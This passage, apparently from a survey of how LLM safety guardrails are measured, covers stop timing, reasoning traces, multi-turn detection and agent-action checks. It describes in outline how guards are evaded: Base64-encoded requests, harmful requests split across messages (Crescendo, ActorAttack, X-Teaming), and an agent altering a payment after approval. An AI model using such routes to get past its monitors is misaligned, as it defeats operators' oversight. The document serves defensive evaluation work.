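Wang and colleagues attribute the gap in the three pairs to the output check having to wait for the model to finish. This can't be the whole explanation, because their measure of extra delay subtracts the model's own response time, and the total time for a request that passes includes one verdict and one complete response in either order. Two other causes seem more likely. An output check has more text to read, and false alarms can make an input check look faster, as they may have done for SelfDefend. All three guards raised more false alarms as input checks than as output checks on the harmless prompts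 used for this timing.

### Prompts, reasoning and responses

Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This reasoning trace doesn't fit neatly into the three stages, because a guard can read it as ordinary text, without access to the model's internals, and still act before the answer begins. The trace can also be harmful when the answer isn't. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that works out how to hide mace from airport security and then refuses to help.

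They built a test set from 1,993 English and Chinese prompts, which they gave to four reasoning models. Two of the models had ordinary safety training, and the other two were versions of the same models that somebody had edited to suppress refusals. After removing incomplete results, they had 5,000 sets of prompt, trace and response. Three larger models labelled each part safe or unsafe by majority vote. Wu and colleagues then tested 18 guard models on all three parts. The guards saw the prompt alongside each trace and each response. These are some of the F1 scores:

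| Guard | Prompts | Reasoning traces | Final responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 8B | 91.2 | 82.6 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 88.4 | 75.7 | 83.6 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 88.3 | 84.3 | 86.1 |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4 | 59.6 | 69.9 |
| Average of all 18 | 75.8 | 66.3 | 70.5 |
| Flagging everything | 73 | 63 | 62 |

The last row shows a hypothetical guard with no skill, whose F1 is calculated from the share of unsafe items. That share is 57% for the prompts, 46% for the traces and 45% for the responses. Because F1 rises with the share, this guard loses ten points between prompts and traces, about as much as the average guard did. The drop is therefore weak evidence that traces are harder to judge.

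Comparing traces with responses is more reliable, because nearly the same share of each is unsafe. The average guard scored four points lower on traces than on responses, although flagging everything would have scored slightly higher on traces. Six of the 18 guards scored lower on traces than they would have by flagging everything. Wu and colleagues are probably right that traces are the hardest part to judge, at least for guards trained mostly on prompts and responses.

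Wu and colleagues also give miss rates and false positive rates, which don't depend on the share of unsafe items, for the guard with the best balance on each part:

| Part | Guard | Unsafe items missed | Safe items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | PolyGuard 8B | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| Reasoning traces | YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 13.7% | 15.8% |
| Final responses | YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 10.6% | 14.8% |

Only the last two rows compare results for the same guard, YuFeng-XGuard. When it read traces, it missed about three more unsafe items per hundred, and its false alarms rose by one per hundred.

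Most of the other guards are strongly biased toward either flagging too much or missing too much. ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 2 flagged far too much at every stage, while WildGuard, Llama Guard 4 and several others missed far more than they wrongly flagged. Moving such a guard to another stage wouldn't correct its bias, though a different threshold might.

Some prompts in the set encode the request, for instance in Base64, which writes data as letters and digits. Checking the output should help with these if the model answers in plain language. PolyGuard's F1 on these cases rose from 4.6 for prompts to 15.3 for traces and 29.9 for responses, but YuFeng-XGuard's fell from 48.4 to 38.9 to 35.2 over the same stages.

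### The position of a stop

An output check that waits for the complete response must either keep the user waiting or let harmful text appear and then withdraw it. A streaming guardrail checks the response as the model generates it and can stop it partway. Testers can then measure the position at which the text stopped.

Let o be the position of the first harmful token, called the onset, and s the position of the first token that the guardrail withholds. If everything before s reaches the user, then

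exposed tokens = max(0, s − o).

Suppose a response turns harmful at token 120. A stop at token 130 exposes ten harmful tokens. A stop at token 60 exposes none, but it comes 60 tokens before the response contains any evidence of harm. The guardrail may have correctly predicted the harm, or it may have reacted to an innocent word and been right by chance. We can't tell which from one response. Exposure, like a count of hits, means little without a false alarm rate on safe responses.

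Many systems don't show each token immediately. If the system holds back the last w tokens, the exposure is max(0, s − w − o), so with w = 10 the stop at token 130 exposes nothing. This buffer makes all text appear slightly late. Without a buffer, the guard's own running time adds to the exposure. At 160 tokens a second, a verdict that takes 36 milliseconds arrives about six tokens late.

*From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the Streaming Content Monitor, which scores every token and stops the response once it has flagged k of them. The operator chooses k, and a larger k means fewer false alarms but later stops.

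Counting flagged tokens over a whole response produces more false alarms as responses get longer. Suppose a guard wrongly flags one safe token in a thousand, independently. In a safe response of 2,000 tokens, it will flag two on average, and with k = 2 it will stop about 59% of such responses. If the rule requires two flagged tokens in a row, it will stop only about 0.2%. Real errors come in clusters, so the second figure is too low, but the two rules can still give the same guard very different false alarm rates.

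### Checking sentence by sentence

A single word is often too little for a guard to judge, and waiting for the complete response is too late, so *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks after each short chunk of text, roughly a sentence. The system holds each chunk in a buffer until the guard approves it, while the model writes the next one.

They report three measures. Detection@k is the share of unsafe responses that the guard flags within the first k sentences. The mean first detection sentence is the average position of the first flag. The streaming false positive rate is the share of safe responses that the guard flags at any point. SentGuard's first flag came at sentence 1.72 on average. The other two measures, averaged over five test sets, compare as follows:

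| Guard | Unsafe responses flagged within two sentences | Safe responses flagged at any point |
|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 90.5% | 7.4% |
| WildGuard 7B | 80.1% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, for complete responses | 77.9% | 18.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73.7% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, for streaming | 69.6% | 9.3% |

Yu and colleagues built one of the five sets, StreamSafe, and used its training portion to train SentGuard. Without StreamSafe, SentGuard's lead over WildGuard in early detection shrinks from about ten points to six. SentGuard's false alarm rate also varies considerably between sets, and it flagged 15.2% of the safe responses in Safe-RLHF.

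Checking a response repeatedly gives a guard more chances to raise a false alarm. The average response in the latency test had 16 chunks. If each check had an independent 0.48% chance of wrongly flagging safe text, about 7.4% of safe responses of that length (1 − 0.9952¹⁶) would trigger at least one false alarm.

Guards trained on complete responses are especially prone to errors on partial ones. WildGuard had an F1 of 95.4 on complete StreamSafe responses, but when it checked responses of the same kind sentence by sentence, it flagged 45% of the safe ones at some point. When Yu and colleagues trained SentGuard only on complete responses, it caught 61% of the unsafe responses in WildGuardTest within two sentences. Adding partial responses to the training data raised that to 89%.

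Detection@k counts from the start of the response, regardless of where the harm begins. Chunks in this test are about ten tokens long, so in the example with harm at token 120, a detection within the first two chunks would come about a hundred tokens before the harm. If the harm is in the first sentence, a detection in the second comes late, but the early and late detections count equally towards Detection@2. The measure favors early flags, and a guard can produce some of them by recognizing that the user's request is harmful.

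The delay depends on how often the guard checks the response and whether the model pauses for each check. Yu and colleagues simulated this with 160-token responses and a guard that takes 36 milliseconds per check. One check at the end adds 36 milliseconds. Sixteen checks that each pause the model add 576 milliseconds. If the model keeps writing during the checks, the same sixteen add only 36 milliseconds at speeds up to 160 tokens a second, because each check finishes before the next chunk is ready. At 320 tokens a second, the model produces chunks faster than the guard can check them, and the delay rises to 102.5 milliseconds. All three arrangements are post-processing with the same guard, but their delays differ by up to a factor of 16.

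Stopping early also saves computation. On WildGuardTest, SentGuard flagged the average unsafe response after processing less than 5% of it, so stopping there would avoid generating about 450 tokens.

### On time, late or never

To measure timing against the onset, someone has to mark where the harm begins. A test set from the developers of Qwen3Guard marks the sentence where it begins in each of 813 unsafe responses. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) used this set in *Predict, Don't React* to test their own streaming guard, StreamGuard. They count a stop as on time if it comes by the end of the marked sentence and as late if it comes afterwards. If the guard never stops the response, they count a miss. Both guards have to flag two steps in a row before a stop counts.

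| Guard (8B) | On time | Late | Missed | Safe responses flagged (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict setting | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |

StreamGuard missed about 40 of the 813 responses and Qwen3Guard-Stream missed about 64. When either guard intervened on this test, it nearly always did so in time.

Qwen3Guard-Stream was trained to detect the point at which a text has already become unsafe, while StreamGuard estimates how likely the text is to become unsafe. To train StreamGuard, Kavumba and colleagues had four language models each write four continuations of every partial response. Another guard model scored the 16 continuations for harm, and the average score became the training target. If 12 continuations scored 1 and four scored 0, the target would be 0.75, even if the partial response contained nothing harmful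 yet. For example, "To build a bomb, first you must" should score high under this method, although it gives no instructions.

This aim makes the definition of "on time" generous. A stop at the second token counts as on time even if the harm begins at token 120. If the marked sentence runs from token 112 to token 140, a stop at token 140 also counts, although 20 harmful tokens have already appeared. Kavumba and colleagues chose the end of the sentence because a harmful sentence usually begins with neutral words and the labels don't identify which later word is the first harmful one.

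In 91% of the 813 responses, the marked sentence is the first one. Only the other 70 or so test whether a guard can let harmless text pass and then react, which is much harder than reacting to an answer that is harmful from the start.

Intervening earlier also raises false alarms. When Kavumba and colleagues trained StreamGuard on the most harmful of the 16 continuations instead of the average, on-time stops rose to 95.1%, but false alarms on XSTest rose from 4.5% to 6.8%. Training on the least harmful one reduced on-time stops to 82.5% and false alarms to 4.1%. A developer who published only the share of on-time stops would have a reason to train on the most harmful continuation.

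### Stops that come too early

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, treat an early stop as a fault. Their guardrail reads the internal state of an existing guard model as the response arrives. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks such a state into a large number of separate features, supplies the signals. Fang and colleagues pick the features, typically 32, that best separate safe from unsafe examples, add them up with weights and stop the response when the total crosses a threshold. (Although the method reads hidden states, they belong to the guard and not to the target model, so it works with text from any source.)

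In the timing test, people marked the harmful tokens in 300 responses, and the first marked token in each counted as the onset. The relative position of an onset or a stop is its token position divided by the length of the response. In a 400-token response, an onset at token 120 has a relative position of 0.30, a stop at token 130 has 0.325, and a stop at token 60 has 0.15.

NExT-Guard's stops had roughly the same distribution as the marked onsets of harm. Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor stopped much more often near the beginning, before the harm began. Fang and colleagues suspect that these two guards react to single keywords.

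Matching distributions are weak evidence that a guardrail stops each response at the right point. If one response turns harmful at 0.2 and another at 0.8, a guardrail that stops the first at 0.8 and the second at 0.2 matches the distribution perfectly but is far off both times. The difference s − o would measure the error for each response, and a tester could report its median and the share of stops that came more than, say, 20 tokens too early or too late.

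It is also unclear whether all the early stops were mistakes, since every response in this test did turn harmful. Kavumba and colleagues would count a stop before the onset as on time, while Fang and colleagues call it premature. An early stop is probably welcome in a filter that blocks nerve agent instructions, but in a writing assistant it may destroy a page of legitimate text. If the guard really is reacting to keywords, it will stop safe pages too. Operators have to judge for themselves whether early stops are desirable, because this can't be determined by measuring timing.

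### Where does the harm begin?

An exact stop position is useful only if the onset is fairly certain. In the bank user's theatre scene, one annotator might mark the opening line, where the character gives a false name, and another might mark the line that gets past the security question. A third might object only to the finished call, because no single line is dangerous.

Li, Sheng and colleagues ran into this problem when they built training data for the Streaming Content Monitor. They first looked for words that were much more probable under a model without safety training than under a safety-trained version of the same model. Then they asked a capable language model to pick out the harmful words. They inspected the results and found neither set of labels reasonable. Instead, they asked a language model which sentences were harmful and labelled the content words in those sentences, such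 as nouns, verbs and adjectives, as harmful. Under this method, the onset is the first content word of the first harmful sentence, which may be a harmless word such as "chemist" or "walk".

In the headline result, the monitor reached a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless responses) above 0.95 after reading 18% of the response on average. This result doesn't account for where the harm began. In a 400-token response, 18% is token 72, which would be late if the harm began at token 10 and early if it began at token 120.

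Fang and colleagues avoided much of the uncertainty by choosing responses in which the harmful part was easy to locate. This makes the labels more reliable, but the test is less typical because it excludes responses in which harm builds up gradually.

A tester can at least show how much the results depend on the labels. If one annotator puts the onset at token 105 and another at token 120, a stop at token 130 exposes 25 tokens by the first label and 10 by the second. A stop at token 110 is late by the first label and early by the second. Reporting results for both labels would show whether two guardrails differ by more than the annotators do.

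### Before an action or after it

An agent is a language model that can use tools. For guardrails on an agent, the important stage is the moment an action takes effect. Suppose the bank lets its assistant transfer money. An output check that reads only the final reply, "I have sent the £500", is too late to stop the transfer, even though it runs before the customer sees the reply.

The token at which a guardrail stops a command hardly matters here. If the model writes a transfer command of 40 tokens, a stop at the last token prevents the transfer just as well as a stop at the first, because nothing happens until the system executes the command. The tester needs the times of the verdict and the execution. The useful measure is the share of irreversible actions that were executed before the verdict.

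The guard's average checking time would hide how many transfers go ahead unchecked. Suppose the system executes each transfer 0.4 seconds after the model finishes the command, and the guard starts checking at the same moment. The guard takes 0.1 seconds for 97% of commands and 0.9 seconds for the rest. Its mean time is 0.124 seconds, well below 0.4, but out of 10,000 transfers, 300 go ahead unchecked. If the system waits for every verdict, no transfer goes ahead unchecked, and the only drawback is that 300 customers wait another half a second. For reversible actions, such as looking up a balance to prepare an answer, the bank might reasonably let the assistant continue and discard the result if the guard flags the action.

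Deciding which actions are irreversible takes judgement, much like marking an onset. A sent email can't be recalled, but a deleted file may still be in a backup. Steps that are harmless on their own can also cause harm together. If the assistant changes a customer's phone number and then prepares a transfer, a guard that blocks only the transfer leaves the new number in place, and a thief could later use it to reset the password.

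The verdict must also apply to the action the system executes. If the guard approves a payment of £50 and the agent then changes the amount to £5,000, the log will contain a verdict before the payment, so a test that compares only their timestamps will count this as a success.

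## Safety granularity: how much text one verdict covers

Safety granularity is the amount of text, or the number of actions, that one verdict covers. A guard that checks each action separately can approve both a change of phone number and a later transfer, because neither looks wrong without the other. Wang and colleagues distinguish three levels. Token-level guardrails examine single words or short strings, sequence-level guardrails judge a whole prompt or response, and session-level guardrails follow a conversation across messages.

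Each level misses something that another catches. Suppose the bank's assistant writes a long, helpful reply about savings accounts and accidentally includes another customer's card number. A token-level check can flag the digits, but a guard that scores the whole reply may classify it as harmless. The token-level check would miss the fraud script, in which a polite caller asks a clerk for help and every word is ordinary. A sequence-level guard can detect that script. But if the user requests the call one line at a time over ten messages, each message looks like a request for stage dialogue, and only a guard that scores the messages together can detect the fraud script. That guard may miss the card number, which is now a few tokens among several thousand.

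*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) formally defines harm that builds up over a conversation. To qualify, the conversation as a whole must break the policy, every message must score below the threshold of a guard that reads one message at a time, and at least one message must score above the threshold of a guard that also reads the history. The category therefore depends on the guards. If the operator lowers the single-message threshold far enough, the same conversation no longer qualifies.

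"Granularity" can also mean how detailed the verdict is. A guard may output only yes or no, grade the severity of the harm, or name the type of hazard. This has little to do with how much text the verdict covers. Llama Guard classifies a whole exchange and names a category, while a keyword filter checks single words and outputs yes or no.

### A single exchange is not a session

Wang and colleagues compared false alarms across the three levels on OR-Bench's harmless prompts. SelfDefend (Direct), which they class as token-level, had the highest false positive rate, at 22.1%. WildGuard flagged more than 10% of the prompts when it read only the prompt (sequence-level) and less than 5% when it also read the response (session-level). Llama Guard and GuardReasoner improved in the same way. The researchers conclude that session-level guardrails raise fewer false alarms because they use the context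 of the whole interaction.

The improvement is probably real, but it can't come from reading a longer conversation. OR-Bench consists of single prompts, so each "session" is one prompt and one response. The versions called session-level are the post-processing versions. Moving WildGuard from before the model to after it changes the stage, the visible text and the granularity label at the same time. The guard also judges a response instead of a request. A question about how to kill a mosquito may look suspicious until the guard reads an answer that recommends a fly swatter. That is a good argument for checking responses, but it doesn't show whether a guard should read earlier messages in a conversation.

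The labels are also inconsistent within *SoK*. Its text gives Llama Guard and ShieldGemma as examples of sequence-level guardrails, but its table classifying all the guardrails marks both as session-level.

SelfDefend's label is doubtful too. The Direct version looks for harmful parts of a prompt but gives one verdict on the whole prompt. The Intent version summarizes what the user wants before it decides. Both versions run at the same stage and read the same text, so comparing them is fairer than comparing the two placements of WildGuard. Intent's score in the ranking corresponds to an FPR of about 9%, if the best guardrail on this measure flagged almost nothing. Intent also let slightly fewer attacks succeed on average, 15.0% against 16.0% for Direct. Looking for harmful parts may therefore cause false alarms, although the summarizing step could also explain the difference.

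### Attacks spread over several messages

Session-level guards should do well against attacks that unfold over several messages if they follow the conversation. Wang and colleagues tested this with two such attacks on Llama 3. Of the three guards they call session-level, WildGuard cut the success rate of one attack, ActorAttack, by about a third, GuardReasoner by about half, and Llama Guard hardly at all (from 22.7% to 22.3%).

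X-Teaming, in which several language models plan the conversation together and adjust it as they go, was much harder to stop. It succeeded in 91 of 100 cases without a guardrail and in 95 or 96 with any of the three guards, an increase that could easily be chance. Only GradientCuff, which isn't session-level, reduced its success substantially, to 64%.

Wang and colleagues take these results as evidence that current session-level guards are weak against advanced multi-turn attacks. The guards did fail, but the reason is unclear. The paper describes them as relying on dialogue history, "both input and output", which could mean the whole conversation or only the latest prompt and response. A guard that receives only the last exchange cannot detect a request split over ten messages, and a bank could fix that by passing it more text. If the guard received all ten messages and still allowed the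 response, the guard model itself failed, and the bank would need a better one. Testers should therefore publish exactly what text the guard received.

One very strange result is that ActorAttack's success rate rose from 22.7% to 89.3% with SmoothLLM, a token-level guardrail. That rise alone pushed SmoothLLM's average attack success rate over all nine attacks above the average with no guardrail. Without it, SmoothLLM's average would have been slightly lower. Wang and colleagues suggest that random character changes work mainly against attacks with gibberish suffixes. This could explain why SmoothLLM didn't stop ActorAttack, but not why the attack succeeded so much more often.

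### Changing only the window

To find out whether a guard benefits from reading more of a conversation, a tester should vary only the window of text it reads. The same guard model would judge the same conversations at the same stage and with the same instructions, using a window of one message, then several, then the whole session. Length alone may raise or lower scores, so the tester should set a separate threshold for each window to keep the FPR per conversation the same, then compare recall.

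Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, come close to this design. They use GradSafe, the guardrail that compares a prompt's gradients with those of known unsafe prompts, and leave its scoring rule unchanged. A window of W user messages slides along the conversation, and the conversation gets the highest score of any window:

conversation score = max over t of S(messages t − W + 1 to t),

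where S is GradSafe's score and t is the last message in the window. With W = 1, GradSafe scores every message alone. The test used 537 multi-turn jailbreaks written by people and 2,000 harmless conversations of similar lengths from WildChat, a collection of real chats.

GradSafe separated attacks from harmless conversations best with a window of one message, and its results got steadily worse as the window grew, even for long conversations. Sheta and colleagues attribute this to dilution, since ordinary messages pull the gradient away from the unsafe pattern. That seems plausible for GradSafe, a method designed for single prompts, but a guard trained on conversations might behave differently. When the researchers changed the target model from Llama 3.1 8B to Qwen2.5-7B, the full history worked best, although GradSafe did little better than guessing.

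The choice of harmless conversations affected the results at least as much as the window size. With a three-message window, GradSafe had an AUROC of 0.98 against 183 conversations that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about subjects such as cooking and travel. The AUROC fell to 0.76 against real conversations from WildChat, and a threshold chosen on the synthetic conversations flagged more than 90% of the real ones. The synthetic conversations were also shorter than the attacks, which made them easier to tell apart.

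Another test used Crescendo, an attack that starts with innocent questions and escalates gradually. On 149 successful attacks, GradSafe had an AUROC of 0.50 with single messages, which is no better than chance. With longer windows it did worse, ranking the attacks below ordinary conversations. The scanner reads only the user's messages, which can stay fairly innocent in a successful Crescendo attack until the model writes the harmful part, so a wider window can't help much if the evidence is in the replies.

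*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) reports the opposite effect of context. It tests a detector called JDPI on recorded conversations, first with only the current user message and then with all the user's messages so far. A conversation counts as flagged if the detector flags it at any point.

| What JDPI read | Harmful conversations missed | Harmless conversations flagged |
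|---|---|---|
| Current message | 6.34% | 51.22% |
| All user messages so far | 4.23% | 21.95% |

The percentages are consistent with a test set of 142 harmful and 82 harmless conversations. If that was the test set, reading the history cut false alarms from 42 to 18 and misses from 9 to 6. The drop in false alarms is large enough to take seriously, but the drop in misses could be chance. JDPI and GradSafe differ in method and test data, so together these results show only that the best window has to be found separately for each guard.

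Comparisons between different texts are less useful here. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from official safety policies, found that 12 of 14 guards on code generation and 13 of 14 on cybersecurity scored higher on conversations than on single statements or instructions. But the conversations also contained model responses, which may have revealed the harm more plainly.

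### Errors per message and per conversation

An FPR per message is not comparable with an FPR per conversation. Suppose a guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and the bank ends any conversation that contains a flag. If the errors are independent, the share of harmless 20-message conversations that the bank ends is

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18.2%.

To keep that share down to 1%, the guard would need an FPR of about 0.05% per message.

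Errors within a conversation usually aren't independent. For example, a security engineer who mentions passwords in one message will probably mention them in the next. If the FPR is 1% per message and each conversation has 20 messages, the share of conversations with a false alarm can be anywhere from 1%, if the same 1% of conversations contain all the false alarms, to 20%, if no conversation has more than one. Finding the actual share requires counting the conversations with at least one false alarm.

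Recall per conversation also rises with the number of harmful messages. A guard that catches only 30% of harmful messages will flag 83% of attacks that contain five of them, again assuming independence. A vendor could accurately advertise a 1% FPR per message and 83% recall per conversation, but the guard would not achieve both figures if they were measured over the same unit.

A guard that rereads the whole history after every message can also repeat the same mistake. Suppose a harmless remark in message 5 triggers a false alarm. The guard reads that remark again after each of messages 6 to 20, so it may raise 16 false alarms in all. Counting flagged messages would then exaggerate the number of people affected, unless the system ends the conversation at the first alarm.

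Differences in conversation length can also make a poor detector look perfect. In CoSafe, a set of multi-turn attacks, the harmful conversations that Mishra and colleagues examined had three user messages each and the harmless ones had one. Message count alone therefore separates the two groups with an AUROC of 1.0. Their own benchmark avoids this because all 1,200 conversations have eight user messages and each harmful conversation is paired with a harmless one on the same topic.

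Reading the full history gets expensive as well. If a conversation has 20 messages of 300 tokens each, checking every message alone takes 6,000 tokens. Rereading everything after each message takes 300 × (1 + 2 + … + 20), or 63,000. A window of three messages takes 17,100. (These figures leave out the policy text, which the guard must read every time.)

*Defensive M2S* (Kim, 2026) shortens the guard's input by compressing a conversation into a single short prompt. On a multi-turn jailbreak benchmark, this cut the average input from 3,231 tokens to 173, and the best guard still caught 93.8% of the attacks. A deployer would also need the guard's false positive rate on harmless conversations compressed the same way, since a bare list of requests may look more suspicious than the chat it came from.

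### Whole conversations and agent logs

Synthetic conversations can make guards look better than they are, as they did with GradSafe. Mishra and colleagues gave whole transcripts to Qwen3Guard 0.6B and Llama Guard 3 1B. Both had an AUROC of about 1.0 on synthetic conversations. On a set with human-written attacks, Qwen3Guard scored 0.997, but Llama Guard fell to 0.695. CRA-Net, a small detector the researchers trained only on synthetic conversations, scored 0.919.

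All 972 conversations in that set had three user messages, so a detector couldn't identify attacks by the number of messages. But the 750 attacks came from CoSafe and the 222 harmless conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared chats, so a detector could do well partly by recognizing the style of each collection. The paired benchmark prevents this, but its text is synthetic, so neither set is enough by itself.

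A correct verdict on a finished transcript may also come too late. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) defines an alternative in which the detector scores the conversation after each message and raises an alarm once the score reaches a threshold. A good detector is accurate and needs few messages to raise the alarm. If the bank's user asks for the ten lines of a fraud call one at a time, an alarm at the fourth request leaves most of the call unwritten, while an alarm at the tenth may prevent only the last line.

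An agent's session includes tool calls and their results as well as messages. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on ATBench, a set of long records of agents at work.

| Guard | F1 on ATBench |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 7.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 8.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 9.8 |
| UniGuard 0.6B | 66.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.5 |
| AgentDoG 4B | 71.1 |

An F1 below 10 probably means that the guard caught no more than about one unsafe record in twenty. Yet Qwen3Guard 0.6B had an F1 of 85.2 on the prompts in WildGuardTest. The better results in the table also need some caution, because if half the records were unsafe, a guard that flagged every record would have an F1 of 67, about the same as GPT-5.2 and UniGuard.

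ATBench differs from ordinary prompts in format as well as length, because tool logs look unlike chat. Pham and colleagues made UniGuard by retraining Qwen3Guard 0.6B on 1,000 safety cases, which they presented as prompts, responses, conversations, agent logs and logs of several agents working together. UniGuard's large gain without a larger model suggests that unfamiliar input caused many of the original guard's errors. To isolate the effect of length, a tester could keep the log format and vary only the number of steps in the guard's input.

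### Two answers from three labels

If a guard has more than two labels, anyone calculating its recall or FPR first needs a rule for which labels count as unsafe. Qwen3Guard labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe. In strict mode, "controversial" counts as unsafe, and in loose mode it counts as safe.

Suppose such a guard judges 100 harmful and 900 harmless prompts:

| Guard's label | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
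|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 70 | 18 |
| Controversial | 20 | 72 |
| Safe | 10 | 810 |

Strict mode has a recall of 90% and an FPR of 10%, while loose mode has a recall of 70% and an FPR of 2%. The bank could also send the 92 controversial prompts to its staff for review. In that case, a test should report the share of prompts that need review as well as recall and FPR.

The choice of mode has a large effect on published scores. These are the F1 scores of Qwen3Guard 8B on English prompts, from the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), with averages for each mode added:

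| Test set | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 |
| Average | 86.2 | 86.3 |

The Qwen Team reports an average of 90.0 for Qwen3Guard, which is higher than either mode's own average because it uses the better mode for each test set, according to a note under the results. The best competing guard, PolyGuard, averages 87.0. Qwen3Guard therefore ranks first if it can switch modes between test sets, but behind PolyGuard if it must use one mode throughout.

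Switching modes between test sets is partly justified, because the sets follow different policies and the extra label exists so that operators can choose how strict to be. But an operator has to choose a mode before seeing the answers, so a fair comparison would choose the mode on separate examples from each source and let the other guards adjust their thresholds on the same examples.

*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) instead lists the two modes as separate guards in a comparison across languages. Qwen3Guard 8B averages 87.1 in loose mode and 78.9 in strict mode. ShieldGemma 9B (86.0) and WildGuard (80.1) fall between these two scores, so whether Qwen3Guard beats them depends on how one label is treated.

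The Qwen Team trained stricter and looser models on different mixtures of safe and unsafe examples, and applied the label "controversial" where their verdicts conflicted. A larger model then helped to correct the labels. "Controversial" therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people disagree. Before using the label to send difficult cases to staff, an operator should check whether its own reviewers find the same cases difficult.

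### A score for each hazard

An average over all hazards can hide almost complete failure on some of them. Kang and colleagues tested 19 guards on more than 400 risk categories. Their benchmark is unrelated to the guard called PolyGuard. On the categories drawn from Instagram's rules, the average F1 over all guards was 0.715 for hate speech but only 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. The benchmark has equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, so flagging everything would score 0.67. A score of 0.273 means the guards let most misrepresentation through.

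Newer guards cover more hazards, but they don't improve on all of them. From the first Llama Guard to Llama Guard 4, the average F1 on the Instagram categories rose from 0.294 to 0.605, and the F1 for misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692. But the F1 for hate speech fell from 0.777 with Llama Guard 3 to 0.734 with Llama Guard 4, so a platform whose main problem is hate speech might get slightly worse results by upgrading.

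Some guards score low because a benchmark tests a different policy from the one they were built to enforce. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 83.5 out of 100 on cybersecurity and 5.3 on categories taken from the EU AI Act. Its training may never have covered many of the practices that the Act restricts. The low score is a limitation for a company that must enforce those rules, but the guard may still be good at the task its developers gave it.

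Kang and colleagues also compared hazards by severity. They added adversarial text to unsafe examples from the EU AI Act and found that guards resisted these attacks better in categories the Act prohibits outright than in less strictly regulated ones. WildGuard let through almost no attacks in the prohibited categories. But legal status is only a rough guide to the amount of harm, and the two groups also differ in subject matter. The guards may have done better because they had more training on the prohibited subjects.

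These scores all measure yes-or-no verdicts, grouped by the hazard in the test example, so they don't show whether a guard can name the hazard. If a guard flags 80 of 100 examples of hate speech but labels 20 of those 80 as violence, its recall for hate speech is 80%, but it names the hazard correctly in only 60 cases. The 80% is the figure that matters when every flag leads to the same refusal. If the bank sends fraud to one team and threats of self-harm to another, it also needs to know how often the guard confuses the two.

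## Adaptability and deployment flexibility: checklists and the tests that supplement them

A guard that detects hate speech well under Instagram's rules may be of little use to a bank with its own rules about fraud and financial advice. The bank can look for another guard or try to adapt the one it has. If it asks vendors whether their guardrails are adaptable, it should say which of three things it means:

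- The guardrail alters inputs as they arrive. SmoothLLM, for example, scrambles characters in each prompt.
- The guardrail can learn to detect new attacks.
- The guardrail can follow a new written policy without retraining.

A guardrail can have one of these abilities without the others. SmoothLLM alters every prompt but has no written policy for the bank to edit. A guard that follows any policy it receives may still miss a new way of disguising a request.

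Readers can't easily tell what "dynamic" means in Wang and colleagues' table of guardrails, because the paper defines the word in two ways, as adaptive and as input-altering. The table lists Rapid Response, a method for updating defences from a few examples of a new attack, as dynamic, although learning from examples doesn't alter the input. It lists a guardrail named Adaptive Guardrail as static. A bank that wanted protection against new attacks and chose a guardrail labelled dynamic could easily end up with SmoothLLM, which alters inputs but doesn't adapt to new attacks.

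### Feature tables

The usual way to compare such abilities is a table of ticks. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, compare their own platform with four other systems:

| System | Policy can change with each request | Adjustable threshold | Open source | Multilingual | Detects manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenGuardrails | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Qwen3Guard | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | Partial |
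| LlamaFirewall | ✗ | ✗ | Partial | English only | ✓ |
| PromptGuard 2 | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | English only | ✗ |
| OpenAI Moderation | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | Limited | ✗ |

("Manipulation" covers attacks such as jailbreaks and prompt injection.)

Wang and Li chose both the columns and the marks, so OpenGuardrails is, unsurprisingly, the only system with five ticks. Some of the crosses are doubtful. OpenAI Moderation gets a cross for thresholds, but in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) got a probability from it for each of 11 kinds of harm, and users can apply their own thresholds to these. Qwen3Guard gets a cross for thresholds because it writes its verdict as text, but Lek and colleagues had to obtain probabilities from it to measure its calibration. PromptGuard 2 gets a cross for detecting manipulation, although it is the detector inside LlamaFirewall, which gets a tick.

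"Partial" could mean, for example, that Qwen3Guard detects jailbreaks but not prompt injection, or that it detects both but misses many of each. Only the first would suit a bank that already has a good filter for prompt injection.

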